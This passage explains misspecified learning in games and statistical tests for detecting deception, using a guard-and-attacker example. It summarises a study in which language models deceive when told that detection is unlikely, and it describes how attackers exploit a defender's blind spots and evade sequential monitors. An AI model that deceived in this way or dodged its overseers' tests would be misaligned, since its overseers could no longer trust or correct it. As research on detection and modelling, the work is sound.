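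A model can be wrong about cause and effect without being misspecified. Esponda and Pouzo describe a government that thinks inflation lowers unemployment, when only unexpected inflation does. As long as the public's forecast of inflation stays fixed, the government's equation can match the data exactly, and the government chooses the same policy it would if it understood the economy.

### An AI agent that underestimates the risk of being caught

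Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, use the same theory to explain some misbehaviour by AI systems. In their model of deception, an agent receives V_H for acting honestly. If it deceives, it receives V_S when it succeeds and V_F when someone catches it, where V_S is more than V_H and V_H is more than V_F. Deception looks worthwhile to the agent only if its estimate of the probability of being caught is below

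(V_S − V_H) / (V_S − V_F).

Honesty is the agent's better choice if the probability of being caught is above a critical value, as the true probability is here. But the agent considers only a limited range of probabilities. If the whole range is below the critical value, the agent deceives forever, since being caught repeatedly can raise its estimate only to the top of the range. If the whole range is above it, the agent is always honest. If the range includes values on both sides, honesty is a fragile Berk-Nash equilibrium. An agent that never deceives gets no evidence about the risk, so it can correct an overoptimistic estimate only by acting on it.

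Xu and colleagues tested this on six families of language models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2. Honesty earned 10, successful deception earned 100 and failed deception lost 100, so the critical probability was 90/200 = 0.45. The instructions to each model described the risk of detection as very low (at most 0.1), very high (at least 0.9) or somewhere from 0.1 to 0.6. Each model played 50 rounds and could see the last ten outcomes. Models told that the risk was very low deceived almost every time, even when detection was nearly certain. Models told that it was very high almost never deceived, even when there was no risk. Those given the middle range deceived less as the risk rose, but often still deceived to some extent when it was above 0.45.

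Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should shape what an agent is able to believe, because changing the real risk may not be enough. Their experiment is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because they put the beliefs into the models' instructions. The results mainly show that these models keep following a stated belief through ten rounds of contrary evidence. They don't show whether ordinary training produces such beliefs.

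### Is the best fit a good fit?

If an agent puts the risk of failure at no more than 0.1 and then fails ten times in a row, that outcome had at most a one in ten billion chance under its own model. In the theory, this makes no difference, because a Berk-Nash player ranks the available models without checking whether the best one fits the data well. The monopolist doesn't check either. Its equilibrium belief predicts average sales of 6.7 at the high price, but actual sales average 2, an error more than four times the size of the normal variation.

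*Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) states the objection formally. As the data grow, a wrong theory can look infinitely less likely than a rival that includes the truth. For the guard, the rival is "always B". Each raid on B is 4/3 times as likely under this rival as under the three-quarters model, and the logarithm of 4/3 is the K of 0.29. After 50 raids, the full record is about 1.8 million times as likely under the rival. The guard could find the error without thinking of this rival, because counting the raids would show that three quarters is too low.

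So a Berk-Nash equilibrium is a prediction about players who do not test their models, though some theorists study players who do. One reply to the objection is that people compare their model with particular rival models, which may also be wrong. *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021) models an agent who can switch to a rival model, and studies which wrong models persist anyway. A guard who holds the three-quarters model and compares it only with the one-quarter model will never switch.

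### Looking where the model says to look

Another reply is that people do not look at all their data. *Mislearning from Censored Data* attributes this reply to Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein, who argued in 2018 that people attend only to what their theory says they need for their decisions. This information may be too coarse to count against the theory. For example, someone who believes that a bad draw makes the next one more likely to be good has no need, on that theory, to keep separate records of what followed good and bad draws, even though those records would show no connection between draws.

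Similarly, a guard who is sure of the three-quarters model may stop listing the sites and keep only a running total of recorded losses. That total matches the forecast whatever the attacker does, so the wrong model fits the data as well as the correct one.

An opponent can exploit this habit. *Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness* (Karabag, Milzman and Topcu, 2025) models a zero-sum game in which a defender sees only part of the situation and can use only a few sensors at each step. The defender assumes that the attacker is playing its equilibrium strategy and uses that assumption to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Inattention blindness occurs when a player is wrong and doesn't know it because it hasn't collected the observations that would reveal the error.

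The defender chooses sensors to minimise the sum of H(s) × Δ(s) over all states. H(s) is the uncertainty left after the sensor readings about whether the game is in state s. Δ(s) is how much the defender's choice of action matters in that state, measured as the gap between the best and worst long-run payoffs among the defender's equilibrium strategies. Uncertainty that would not affect a decision therefore adds nothing to the sum.

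Karabag and colleagues' first proposition shows that this is sensible for a player facing an opponent with a fixed and known strategy. If the weighted uncertainty never exceeds α, the player's expected total payoff is within α/(1 − γ) of what full information would give, where γ is the discount factor per round. The guarantee disappears if the opponent departs from the expected strategy. In their second proposition, the attacker knows the defender's readings and assumptions, and at each step picks the action that is worst for the defender given the defender's current belief. The defender's expected payoff is then at most the security value, so the attacker risks nothing on average by deviating.

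A small example in the paper shows how the blindness arises. The attacker first goes left or right, then ends up in an upper or a lower room, and the defender's correct response depends on both. The attacker does slightly better on the right in ordinary play, so the defender assumes the attacker went right and uses the sensor that distinguishes up from down. If the attacker goes left, the readings look normal and the defender responds wrongly every time. Finding this trick requires the attacker to plan two steps ahead, so the paper's one-step rule does not find it.

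In a larger simulation, a defender moves along the top row of an 11-by-11 grid while an attacker tries to reach that row as far from the defender as possible. At each step, the defender can read either the attacker's horizontal or vertical position, with 70% accuracy. An equilibrium attacker avoids moving sideways early because the defender would have time to follow, so the defender seldom checks the horizontal sensor at that stage. The payoffs are averages over 1,000 runs, except the first, which is the calculated value of the game.

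| What the defender faces | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|
| Equilibrium attacker, with full information | −0.894 |
| Equilibrium attacker, with one position sensor per step | −0.958 |
| Exploiting attacker, with one position sensor per step | −2.876 |

Limited sight adds very little to the defender's loss until the attacker exploits it, and then the loss triples. The exploiting attacker moves sideways early. Even when the defender checks the horizontal sensor and gets a correct reading, the defender's model gives that position such a low probability that, under Bayes' rule, the defender dismisses the reading as noise. More horizontal readings improve the defender's beliefs, but often too late for the defender to cover the ground.

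Karabag and colleagues also generated 100 random games, each with ten states, four actions per player and ten sensors. The defender did better with their rule for choosing sensors than when choosing at random or to reduce overall uncertainty, and extra sensors helped. The attacker gained by exploiting the defender's beliefs no matter how the defender chose sensors, except when the defender could see everything. These gains depend on the attacker knowing what the defender's sensors report, which a real attacker might have to guess.

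### Errors that pay

A wrong model may also last because it benefits its holders. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober 2020, revised 2025) studies two groups with different models whose members meet at random to play a game. Players adopt the best-fitting belief their model allows and play their best response to it. The group with the higher real payoffs grows. An established model is evolutionarily stable against a new one if its holders earn at least as much as the newcomers whenever the newcomers are sufficiently rare.

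In one of their games, two firms each choose how much to produce. Suppose the price starts at 12 above the cost of a unit and falls by 1 for every unit sold. Two firms that understand this produce 4 units each and earn 16 each. If one firm instead believes that the price falls by only 0.5 per unit, and infers the starting price from the market, it produces 6 units. Its better-informed rival cuts back to 3, and the price ends up 3 above cost. The mistaken firm earns 18 and the rival earns 9. The mistaken firm infers a starting price of 7.5 above cost, so it predicts a price of 7.5 − 9 × 0.5 = 3 above cost, which is exactly the average price it sees.

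The error works as a commitment. If its rival produces 3, a well-informed firm would produce only 4.5, so its threat to produce 6 would not be credible, whereas the mistaken firm wants to produce 6. The advantage depends on rivals recognising the mistaken firm, because they cut back only if they expect it to produce more. He and Libgober show that if players in a single, fixed game can't tell which group an opponent belongs to, and know how opponents play on average, a wrong model can't beat the correct one.

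When the game varies, a player with a fixed false belief can play only one way. A wrong model that allows several beliefs is more flexible, because its holders can learn a different useful error in each game. He and Libgober prove that such a model can invade a population of correct players if those players earn less in some game than they would by committing to a strategy in advance, and if the data are good enough to tell the games apart. They also give conditions under which no single fixed belief could do so. Players with such a model may do worse than correct players against every kind of opponent while they are rare, but better overall once they are common, because they learn different beliefs from playing each other.

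Wrong and correct models can also coexist. In the centipede game, two players take turns to continue or stop, up to a maximum of K moves. Each decision to continue adds g to the players' combined payoff, but a player who continues and then sees the other stop is worse off by ℓ than if they had stopped first. Two correct players stop at once and gain nothing. Some players have coarse expectations, like those in Ettinger and Jehiel's theory of deception, and assume that an opponent is equally likely to stop at every move. They keep going almost to the end, and correct players who meet them do the same before stopping just in time to profit. If g is more than 2ℓ/(K − 2), the stable share of coarse players is

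1 − ℓ / (g(K − 2)),

which is always more than half. With ten moves, g = 1 and ℓ = 2, it is 75%. In a more competitive version, where whoever stops takes the whole pot, correct players earn more whatever the shares, and the coarse players die out.

Selection of this kind would not preserve the guard's wrong model. The guard's game is zero-sum, so a guard who commits to a strategy in advance earns at most the security value of −1.5 a round, which a guard with the right model can already guarantee. Against an attacker who knows the guard's strategy, no error can improve on −1.5, and this one loses an extra 0.75 a round. If guards copied whichever guard lost least, the error would disappear even if none of them noticed the raids on B.

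## Testing whether the observed play fits the model

A guard can also find the error directly by checking how likely the recorded raids would be if the forecast were right. Bayesian updating doesn't answer that question. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey of how AI agents predict one another, points out that updating can put all the probability on a model that is still badly wrong. The guard has to test the model separately and decide in advance how unlikely the record must be under the forecast to raise an alarm.

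### Testing a known strategy

Suppose the guard plans to check the forecast after eleven raids. If the attacker really hits B in three rounds out of four, the chance that all eleven raids hit B is 0.75^11, or about 4.2%. Statisticians often reject a model when the result had less than a 5% chance under it, so the guard rejects the forecast if all eleven raids hit B. Ten raids would not be enough, because the chance that all ten hit B is 5.6%. With eleven, the guard wrongly rejects a correct forecast about one time in 24.

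The guard can get the same answer from a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed play under a rival strategy divided by its probability under the predicted one. If the rival strategy is "always B", each raid on B multiplies the ratio by 1/0.75 = 4/3, so the ratio first passes 20 on the eleventh raid.

The attacker can test the guard in the same way. A guard who knew the value of both sites would flip a coin, but the attacker suspects that this one defends A in three out of four rounds. The ratio in favour of the suspicion is multiplied by 1.5 each time the guard defends A and by 0.5 each time the guard defends B. If the guard is flipping a coin, the ratio stays the same on average, since half of 1.5 plus half of 0.5 is 1. The ratio then behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with one unit and plays a fair game. Such a gambler has at most a one in 20 chance of ever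 reaching 20 units, by a result that Jean Ville published in 1939. The attacker can therefore check the ratio after every round and stop as soon as it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

To work out how long this takes, it helps to use logarithms, because they turn multiplication into addition. A round with the guard at A adds ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405 to the evidence, and a round with the guard at B takes away ln 2 ≈ 0.693. If the guard really is at A three quarters of the time, the average gain per round is

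0.75 × 0.405 − 0.25 × 0.693 ≈ 0.131.

This average is the KL divergence between the real strategy and the coin flip. The attacker needs ln 20 ≈ 3.0 units of evidence, which takes about 3.0/0.131 ≈ 23 rounds.

No other test with the same false-alarm limit can be faster on average. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (2025) proves this for tests that are certain to reject eventually if the model is wrong. Such a test must reject with certainty if the guard is biased, and with a probability of at most 5% if the guard is flipping a coin. This requires at least ln(1/0.05) ≈ 3.0 units of evidence on average, because the verdict can't contain more evidence than the data it is based on. The average evidence collected is the average number of rounds multiplied by the KL divergence, so the average number of rounds must be at least 3.0 divided by the KL divergence.

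*Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that the likelihood-ratio test needs at most the same amount of evidence plus the most that one round can contribute, which is 0.693 here. The attacker's average wait is therefore between 23 and 28 rounds.

Small deviations take much longer to detect. If the guard defends A in 60% of rounds, the KL divergence from the coin flip is only 0.020, and the attacker would need about 149 rounds to detect the difference. The KL divergence shrinks roughly with the square of the deviation, so a deviation two and a half times smaller takes more than six times as long to detect. Gauthier and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated football match on a grid, where one player avoided aggressive moves slightly too often.

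Both examples use a rival strategy that happens to be exactly right. If the guard compares the forecast with "always B" and the attacker hits A even once, the ratio falls to zero and stays there. The usual remedy is to average the likelihood ratio over many rivals. If the guard gives equal weight to every possible rate of attack on B, the averaged ratio after n straight raids on B is (4/3)^n / (n + 1), which passes 20 on the 22nd raid. The guard waits twice as long for an alarm as with "always B", but a single raid on A no longer reduces the ratio to zero. Ville's limit on false alarms still holds, because each likelihood ratio has an expected value of 1 when the forecast is correct, and so does their average.

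### Testing without a rival strategy

*Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) tests a predicted strategy without comparing it to rival predictions. The test scores how well the record of an agent's actions fits the prediction. It also scores simulated records, usually 50, with actions drawn from the predicted strategy, to estimate how much the score varies by chance. It rejects the prediction if the real record's score is too far from the typical simulated score.

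The choice of score matters. One proposed score divides the predicted probability of each action by the probability of the most likely action, then averages the results. In the guard's forecast, a raid on B scores 1 and a raid on A scores 1/3, so an attacker who plays as predicted averages about 0.83. An attacker who always hits B averages 1. The test can reject this suspiciously good fit because it checks for deviations in both directions.

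This score is useless to the attacker, though, because it is always 1 when the guard's two positions are predicted to be equally likely. *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) reports the same problem for a detector that keeps a running total of prediction errors. Another of Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's scores compares overall frequencies, so it would reveal a guard who is at A too often. But it fails for strategies whose probabilities change randomly from round to round, because their frequencies all average out to the same values over a long record. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy therefore combine several scores.

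They simulated 1,000 interactions of 10,000 rounds each, half with a correct prediction and half with a wrong one. With suitable scores, the test was right in nearly every round, even when agents had 20 actions to choose from. It did less well when agents adapted to each other. It seldom rejected correct predictions, but it missed many wrong ones. The test uses only observed play, so it can't find an error about how the opponent would react to a move the tester never makes. For example, the guard stands at B three times in a row only once in 64 tries, so it would rarely see how the attacker responds to that. Accuracy rose when the tester chose its own moves at random, which revealed more of the opponent's behaviour.

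An attacker can also match the forecast frequencies exactly and still be detectable from the order of play. Ganzfried (2023), in *Nonparametric Strategy Test*, gives the example of a player who repeats rock, paper, scissors forever. Each action comes up a third of the time, as it should, but an opponent who spots the cycle can win every round. Ganzfried's test therefore has two parts. A chi-squared test compares the number of times each action occurred with the number expected. A runs test counts the unbroken runs of the same action and compares the total with what independent choices would produce. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, the test runs each part at the 2.5% level.

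Suppose the attacker repeats the cycle B, B, B, A. The guard expected three raids in four on B, which matches the cycle, so the chi-squared test will never reject the forecast. But after 60 raids the cycle has produced 30 runs, while independent choices with the same totals would average 23.5, so the runs test rejects the forecast.

Ganzfried applied the test to 500 people who each played 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a computer. It rejected independent, uniform play for 195 of them, or 39%. The runs test did most of the work. At the 5% level, the chi-squared test alone would have rejected 36 people and the runs test alone 210. Ganzfried concludes that the remaining 61% were following the uniform strategy, but a failure to reject is weak evidence for that after so few rounds. For someone who plays rock 43% of the time and splits the rest evenly, even a likelihood-ratio test against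 the right rival would need about 150 rounds. (Other methods look for order by measuring how far a record of play can be compressed.)

### Detecting a change of strategy

An attacker might play as the guard predicts for a while and then switch. Suppose 75 of the first 100 raids hit B, as predicted, and every later raid hits B. A 5% test on the total number of raids on B would take about 33 more rounds to reject the forecast, because it pools the later rounds with the first 100, which match the forecast.

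Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, review methods for this problem. The simplest is the Shewhart chart, which raises an alarm when the latest observation alone is surprising enough. It can't help the guard, since a single raid on B is never surprising. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, also uses past observations. It keeps a score W, which starts at zero and changes after every round n:

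W(n) = max(0, W(n − 1) + ln [probability under the rival / probability under the forecast])

While the opponent plays as predicted, the logarithm is negative on average, so the score keeps falling back to zero and old evidence for the forecast can't build up. If the opponent switches to the rival strategy, the average step becomes the KL divergence, and the score climbs until it reaches a threshold.

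With "always B" as the rival, a raid on B adds 0.288 to the guard's score and a raid on A resets it to zero. At a threshold of 3, the alarm goes off after eleven raids in a row on B, so the guard detects the switch within eleven rounds. But an attacker who never departs from the forecast will also produce eleven raids in a row on B, after 91 rounds on average. The 4.2% calculated earlier applies only to a single check of eleven raids. If the guard waits for 20 in a row, detection can take nine rounds longer, but the average time to a false alarm grows to 1,257 rounds, about 14 times as long.

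According to Xie and colleagues, as false alarms become very rare, the shortest possible average delay approaches the logarithm of the average time between false alarms, divided by the KL divergence, and CUSUM achieves it. For an average of 1,257 rounds between false alarms, this gives a delay of about 25 rounds, which is somewhat too long for this small example. In one of their illustrations, the average of a noisy signal shifts by a tenth of its standard deviation after 500 observations. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detects the change after 60 more observations, but with a threshold of 1 it raises a false alarm at observation 112.

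The method requires knowing the strategies before and after the switch, which a player may not. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes AI agents that instead learn a model of the opponent during play. One, called DriftER, tracks how often its predictions fail and learns a new model when it detects a switch. Both DriftER and a related method that compares successive models rely on the opponent keeping one strategy long enough for it to be learned.

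### Betting on missed gains

The main test in Gauthier and colleagues' paper requires only the payoffs, not a predicted strategy or a rival one to compare it with. If a player repeatedly misses the same gain, that is evidence against equilibrium.

The test works like a series of bets. A monitor rescales all payoffs to run from 0 to 1 and picks one player and one alternative action. In each round, X is the payoff the player received minus the payoff the alternative would have earned against the same move by the opponent. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and multiplies it each round by

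1 − λX,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the bet. A missed gain makes X negative, and the money grows. In equilibrium X averages zero or more, so the bet is fair or worse than fair, and Ville's result limits the chance that the money ever gets large. Statisticians call a multiplier of this kind, which never averages more than 1 if the hypothesis is true, an e-value.

The monitor runs a separate bet for every action of every player, so it needs a higher threshold for each bet. This threshold is the total number of actions divided by the accepted false-alarm probability. With two players, two actions each and a limit of 5%, the threshold is 4/0.05 = 80. The monitor can stop at any time and the false-alarm probability will still be within the limit. By contrast, a guard who repeats an ordinary 5% test after every raid will raise false alarms far more than 5% of the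 time. Gauthier and colleagues compare this practice to p-hacking, which means re-analysing data until something looks significant.

The guard can run this test with the wrong value for B. The rescaled payoffs are 0 for a loss of 3, 2/3 for a loss of 1, and 1 for no loss. When the attacker hits B and the guard is at A, the guard would have saved 1 by standing at B, so X is −1/3. When the guard is at B, X is 0. The guard is at A in three rounds out of four, so the average missed gain is 1/4.

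Gauthier and colleagues prove a limit on the average time to detection if the monitor spreads its money evenly over all values of λ. If b is the threshold and η the average missed gain, the average number of rounds is at most

12 × [ln b + ln(4/η) + ln(3/2)] / η².

For b = 80 and η = 1/4, this is about 1,450 rounds. A direct calculation gives a much smaller number. With λ = 1, the guard's imaginary money grows by a third in each round spent at A, so it passes 80 on the 16th such round, which comes after about 21 rounds on average.

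The limit is so much larger because it has to hold for every game with an average missed gain of 1/4. In the worst case, X is −1 in 62.5% of rounds and +1 in the rest. A monitor who set λ = 1 would lose everything the first time X was +1. The best bet is λ = η = 1/4, and the money would take about 139 rounds to reach 80. The guard's money grows almost seven times as fast because the attacker never hits A, so the guard's bets never lose.

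The other factor of ten comes from the proof, which counts only the money bet at values of λ between η/4 and η/2 and uses a low estimate of how fast that money grows. The test itself does much better. If the guard spreads the money evenly over all values of λ, the total passes 80 after about 29 rounds. This figure is more realistic because λ = 1 is the best choice only in hindsight. A guard who bet everything at λ = 1 would have nothing left the first time they foiled a raid on A, since X would be +1.

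The guard's own missed gains trigger the alarm. Under the guard's model, the attacker earns 0.75 a round from either site, so it misses no gains by always hitting B. The guard learns that defending A so often isn't a best response, but has no evidence that the attacker is irrational.

In one experiment, Gauthier and colleagues simulated 300 runs of 4,000 rounds in which both players kept to the equilibrium. The monitor was set to allow a 20% chance of a false alarm, but only three runs produced one, partly because the bets were small. They also describe a variant that limits the share of alarms that are false instead of the chance of any false alarm. It can raise the alarm when two bets each reach half the usual threshold, and it was never slower than the original in simulations where both players were missing small gains. Both versions depend on what players would have earned from actions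 they didn't take, and working this out may require a model of the game in practice.

### Why the guard's losses reveal nothing

The simplest check would be to compare the guard's recorded losses with the forecast, but the losses average 0.75 a round whichever site the attacker hits.

In any zero-sum game, a player who uses an equilibrium mix can't tell from their own average payoff which of the actions the opponent might sensibly choose is being used. The mix makes the opponent's average gain the same for each of those actions, and one side's gain is the other's loss, so the player's average payoff is the same too. The survey of learning in multiagent environments describes an agent called BPR+ that detects a change of opponent by a drop in its own performance. An agent like this would not detect the attacker.

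The individual losses contain more information than their average. A recorded loss of 3 would occur in one round in 16 if the attacker played as predicted, but never if the attacker always hits B. The variance of the recorded losses, a measure of their spread around the average, would be 0.56 under the forecast but is actually 0.19.

The table compares how long the guard needs to detect an attacker who always hits B.

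| Test | What the guard needs | Raids before an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven straight raids on B, checked once | The predicted strategy | 11 |
| Likelihood ratio against "always B" | The predicted strategy and the right rival | 11 |
| Likelihood ratio averaged over all rates | The predicted strategy | 22 |
| Bets on missed gains, spread over all λ | Believed payoffs for every action | About 29 on average |
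| Average recorded loss | Believed payoffs and a forecast | Never |

### A robot that tests its victim

A deceiver also relies on a model to predict how the misled player will behave. *Dynamic Hypergames for Synthesis of Deceptive Strategies with Temporal Logic Objectives* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) gives the deceiver a way to test this model. In its example, a robot moves around a grid while an observer tries to trap it. The robot has to visit two of three marked regions while avoiding obstacles, and it must stay out of the third until it has reached a particular one of the other two. The observer can move its one trap among four cells at every step. Both choose their moves at the same time.

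The observer doesn't know the task and assumes that the robot is heading for one of the three regions. It uses CUSUM to guess which one, keeping a score for each region that rises when the robot's latest moves fit that region better than the current guess. When a region's score passes the threshold, the observer switches its guess to that region. It always places the trap where it would best stop a robot heading for the guessed region. The observer's model is misspecified because it allows only single destinations as goals, and the real task isn't one of them.

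This is a level-2 hypergame in which the observer's perceived game changes during play. The robot knows the observer's list and guessing rule, so it can work out the observer's current guess and where the trap will go next. Li and colleagues therefore treat the game as a planning problem for the robot alone. Each state records the robot's position, its progress with the task, the observer's current guess, and the recent moves that affect that guess. Standard methods then find the plan most likely to succeed. The robot chooses each move partly for its effect on what the observer will believe.

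The robot completed its task 97.23% of the time, compared with 33.55% when the observer knew the task and both sides played their equilibrium strategies. The higher figure assumes that the observer guesses and reacts exactly as the robot predicts, so the gap depends on the robot's knowledge as well as the observer's ignorance. In a second grid, the observer had to wait up to three steps before moving the trap again, and the robot succeeded more often when the wait was longer.

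If the robot is wrong about the observer, its plan may fail, so Li and colleagues add a likelihood-ratio test. Let R be the probability of the observer's recorded actions under the predicted strategy, divided by their probability under the best-fitting strategy, which gives each action in each state the share of times the observer chose it there. If the prediction is right and the record is long, −2 ln R approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. The robot rejects its prediction if −2 ln R is above the 95th percentile of that distribution.

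Li and colleagues tested this with an observer that followed the predicted strategy for four steps and then placed the trap at random. The test raised an alarm at step 7. This quick detection shows little about the statistics, because the predicted strategy is deterministic, with one trap position for each state. As soon as the observer chooses any other position, R is zero and −2 ln R is infinite, which is above any threshold. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy had already remarked that no statistical analysis is needed when the predicted strategy is deterministic. The second grid has three trap positions, so a random choice can match the prediction by luck, and step 7 was probably the first time it didn't.

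To allow for slips, a robot could assume that the observer departs from the prediction 5% of the time. An observer who picks among three positions at random departs from it two thirds of the time. Each departure would then multiply the likelihood ratio by about 13, and each match by about 0.35. Two departures would raise the ratio above 20, even after two chance matches.

The chi-squared curve is also unreliable for short records. In the guard's game, −2 ln R rises by 0.575 with each straight raid on B, and the 5% threshold for a single unknown probability is 3.84, so the test would reject the forecast after seven straight raids on B. But an attacker who plays exactly as predicted has a 13% chance of raiding B seven times in a row, so the real false-alarm rate is more than twice the stated 5%.

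On a grid the problem is worse, because the robot may never return to the same state. Each new state then adds an unknown probability that must be estimated from one observation. Suppose the prediction gives two trap positions an equal chance in every state, and no state occurs twice. The best-fitting strategy gives each observed choice a probability of 1, so −2 ln R rises by 1.39 at every step whatever the observer does. The threshold starts higher but grows more slowly, and −2 ln R overtakes it at step 42. The test would accept every observer for 41 steps and reject every observer after that, including one playing exactly as predicted.

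Li and colleagues also give two different rules for rejecting the prediction. In their theory, they compare −2 ln R with the chi-squared threshold, but in the experiment they describe rejecting the prediction when the likelihood of the observed actions is 0.05 or less. Any particular sequence of five coin flips has a likelihood of 1/32, so the second rule would reject a correct prediction of coin-flipping after five steps. These faults don't affect the 97.23% figure, which comes from the planning method.

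### Opponents who do not keep to one strategy

Most of these tests assume that the opponent uses a fixed strategy, or switches once from one fixed strategy to another, but a deceiver does not have to do either. For example, an attacker who knows that the guard's alarm goes off after eleven straight raids on B can avoid setting it off by raiding A every eleventh round.

A likelihood-ratio test's limit on false alarms depends only on what happens when the forecast is right, so it holds however a deceiver plays. The formulas for detection time do assume that the deceiver's strategy stays the same, because they divide by that strategy's KL divergence. Gauthier and colleagues' test of missed gains needs a similar assumption even for its false-alarm limit. They assume that the players draw each round's actions independently from one fixed joint strategy, and they leave opponents who learn and respond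 to detection for future work.

A deceiver can also fail a test on purpose. Ganzfried describes a cautious approach in which a player starts with the equilibrium strategy, tests the opponent after a set number of rounds, and tries to exploit only opponents who fail. Suppose a guard who knows that both sites are worth 3 does this, and estimates the attacker's habits by counting past raids. The attacker hits A for the first 20 rounds, which loses nothing because the guard is choosing sites by coin flip. The test then rejects random play, and the guard switches to protecting A every round. If the attacker now switches to B, the guard's count will still favour A for another 20 rounds. The attacker gains 3 per round, or 60 in total, where equilibrium play would have earned 30. The guard was right that the attacker had not been choosing at random, but wrong to treat the first 20 rounds as a guide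 to the next 20.

Deception is harder to guard against when a player's depth of reasoning is limited, because the player can't include the strategies of an opponent who thinks further ahead among the possibilities it considers. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) presents an anomaly check designed for this case. It lets an agent realise that an opponent is deceiving it even when the agent can't work out how.

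## Working out why the play does not fit

After eleven straight raids on B, the guard has good reason to drop the forecast but still doesn't know what the attacker is doing. The right reply depends on why the run happened. If it was luck, the guard should change nothing, and if the attacker wants B more than the guard supposed, the guard should defend it more often. The table lists the main explanations and the later evidence that would favour each.

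| Explanation of the raids on B | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Chance or a slip | The run ends, and about one later raid in four hits A |
| The attacker values B more than the guard thinks | Raids move to A once the guard defends B often enough |
| The attacker is playing another equilibrium of the same game | The game has several equilibria, and the raids fit one of them |
| The attacker reasons less deeply than the guard assumed | Raids stay on B whatever the guard does |
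| The attacker reasons more deeply than the guard assumed | Raids shift as soon as the guard does, or sooner |
| The attacker has a wrong model, such as a belief that A is empty | Raids change when the attacker learns what A holds |
| The attacker is pretending | Raids change soon after the guard adapts to them |

The guard can rule out the possibility that the other player is following a different equilibrium, because this game has only one. The couple choosing between boxing and a concert have two equilibria in which they meet, one at each event. If he goes to the concert expecting to meet her there, and she goes to the boxing match expecting to meet him, they miss each other even though each knows exactly what the other wants.

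### Reading values from play

The attacker can infer the guard's error from p, the probability of defending A, because an equilibrium guard picks the p that makes both sites equally attractive. If the guard thinks the sites are worth v_A and v_B, then v_A(1 − p) = v_B p, which gives

v_A / v_B = p / (1 − p).

For p = 3/4 the ratio is 3. Play reveals only the ratio, since values of 30 and 10 would give the same p as 3 and 1. The estimate is also rough. If the guard was at A in 75 of 100 rounds, the 95% range for p runs from about 0.67 to 0.83, so the ratio could be anywhere from 2 to 5.

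The formula gives the values that the guard thinks the attacker has, because a guard's equilibrium mix balances the attacker's options. The guard's own costs affect the attacker's mix instead. Suppose both sites are worth 3 but defending B costs the guard 1.5 in effort. In equilibrium the guard still defends each site half the time, and the attacker hits B three times in four. A guard who stays at A three rounds in four out of laziness is not playing an equilibrium, and an attacker who uses the formula will wrongly attribute a belief about B to that guard. The mistake doesn't hurt the attacker at first, because hitting B is the best reply whether the guard is lazy or holds that belief.

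The guard learns much less from the attacker's choices. While the guard is at A three times in four, a raid on B earns 3v_B/4 and a raid on A earns v_A/4, where v_A and v_B are the attacker's own values. The guard can therefore infer from constant raids on B only that v_B is more than a third of v_A. An attacker who valued B at 1.01 would behave just like one who valued it at 3, so even a hundred more raids would not help the guard tell them apart.

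The guard can find the value by varying p. An attacker who knows p will hit B whenever p is above v_A/(v_A + v_B). The guard could lower p in small steps, waiting at each one until the attacker has had time to notice. The raids will move to A when p falls below one half, which shows that the attacker values the sites equally. The experiment also lowers the guard's loss from 2.25 a round to 1.5. Trencsenyi's program, which searches for perceived games that would explain a surprising outcome, works from a finished record, so it can't run such experiments.

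### A move that should never happen

Constant raids on B were unlikely under the guard's model, but possible. Bayes' rule fails after a move the model gives zero probability, and game theorists have two standard ways to interpret such a move.

Suppose the attacker could take a job that pays 2 a round and causes the guard no loss. The guard calculates that a raid earns the attacker 0.75 on average, so the attacker should always take the job. Raiders appear anyway, and the guard has to pick a site to defend before knowing their target.

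One interpretation is that the attacker slipped. Reinhard Selten proposed in 1975 that theorists should imagine a tiny chance of error, sometimes called a tremble, at every move. David Kreps and Robert Wilson built on this in 1982 with sequential equilibrium, in which the theorist works out beliefs by Bayes' rule with the errors included, then lets the chance of error shrink towards zero. The resulting beliefs are defined even after moves that should never happen. A slip doesn't help predict the attacker's next move, so the guard expects an ordinary round and defends A three times in four. If several kinds of opponent might have slipped, the modeller can assume almost any ratio between their error rates, so the theory often allows many different beliefs.

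The other interpretation, forward induction, is that the raiders moved deliberately, as part of a plan that could justify the move. Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens made the idea prominent in 1986. By the guard's figures, a raid on B can never earn more than 1, which is less than the job pays. Only a raid on A, worth 3, could be better than the job, so the guard should conclude that the raiders are heading for A and defend it with probability 1.

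Both interpretations assume that the guard has the payoffs right. The attacker actually values B at 3 and goes there, gaining 2.25 on average if the guard blames a slip and 3 if the guard uses forward induction. The guard therefore does worse with forward induction, even though it is the more sophisticated inference.

When the guard is at A three times in four, a raid on B earns on average 0.75 times B's value, which is better than the job only if B is worth more than about 2.67. A guard who is willing to doubt the payoffs should therefore suspect that B is worth nearly as much as A and start flipping a coin to choose between them. Raids would then earn 1.5, and the attacker would take the job.

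Later rounds help separate the three explanations. If slips happen once in a hundred rounds, the chance that three raids in a row are all slips is one in a million. A raid on B immediately contradicts forward induction, because no plan that ends at B could have justified turning down the job.

### Revising a ranking after a surprise

Bahman Gharesifard and Jorge Cortés developed a step-by-step method for players to correct their picture of an opponent. It applies to hypergames in which players take turns, see every move, and rank outcomes without putting numbers on them.

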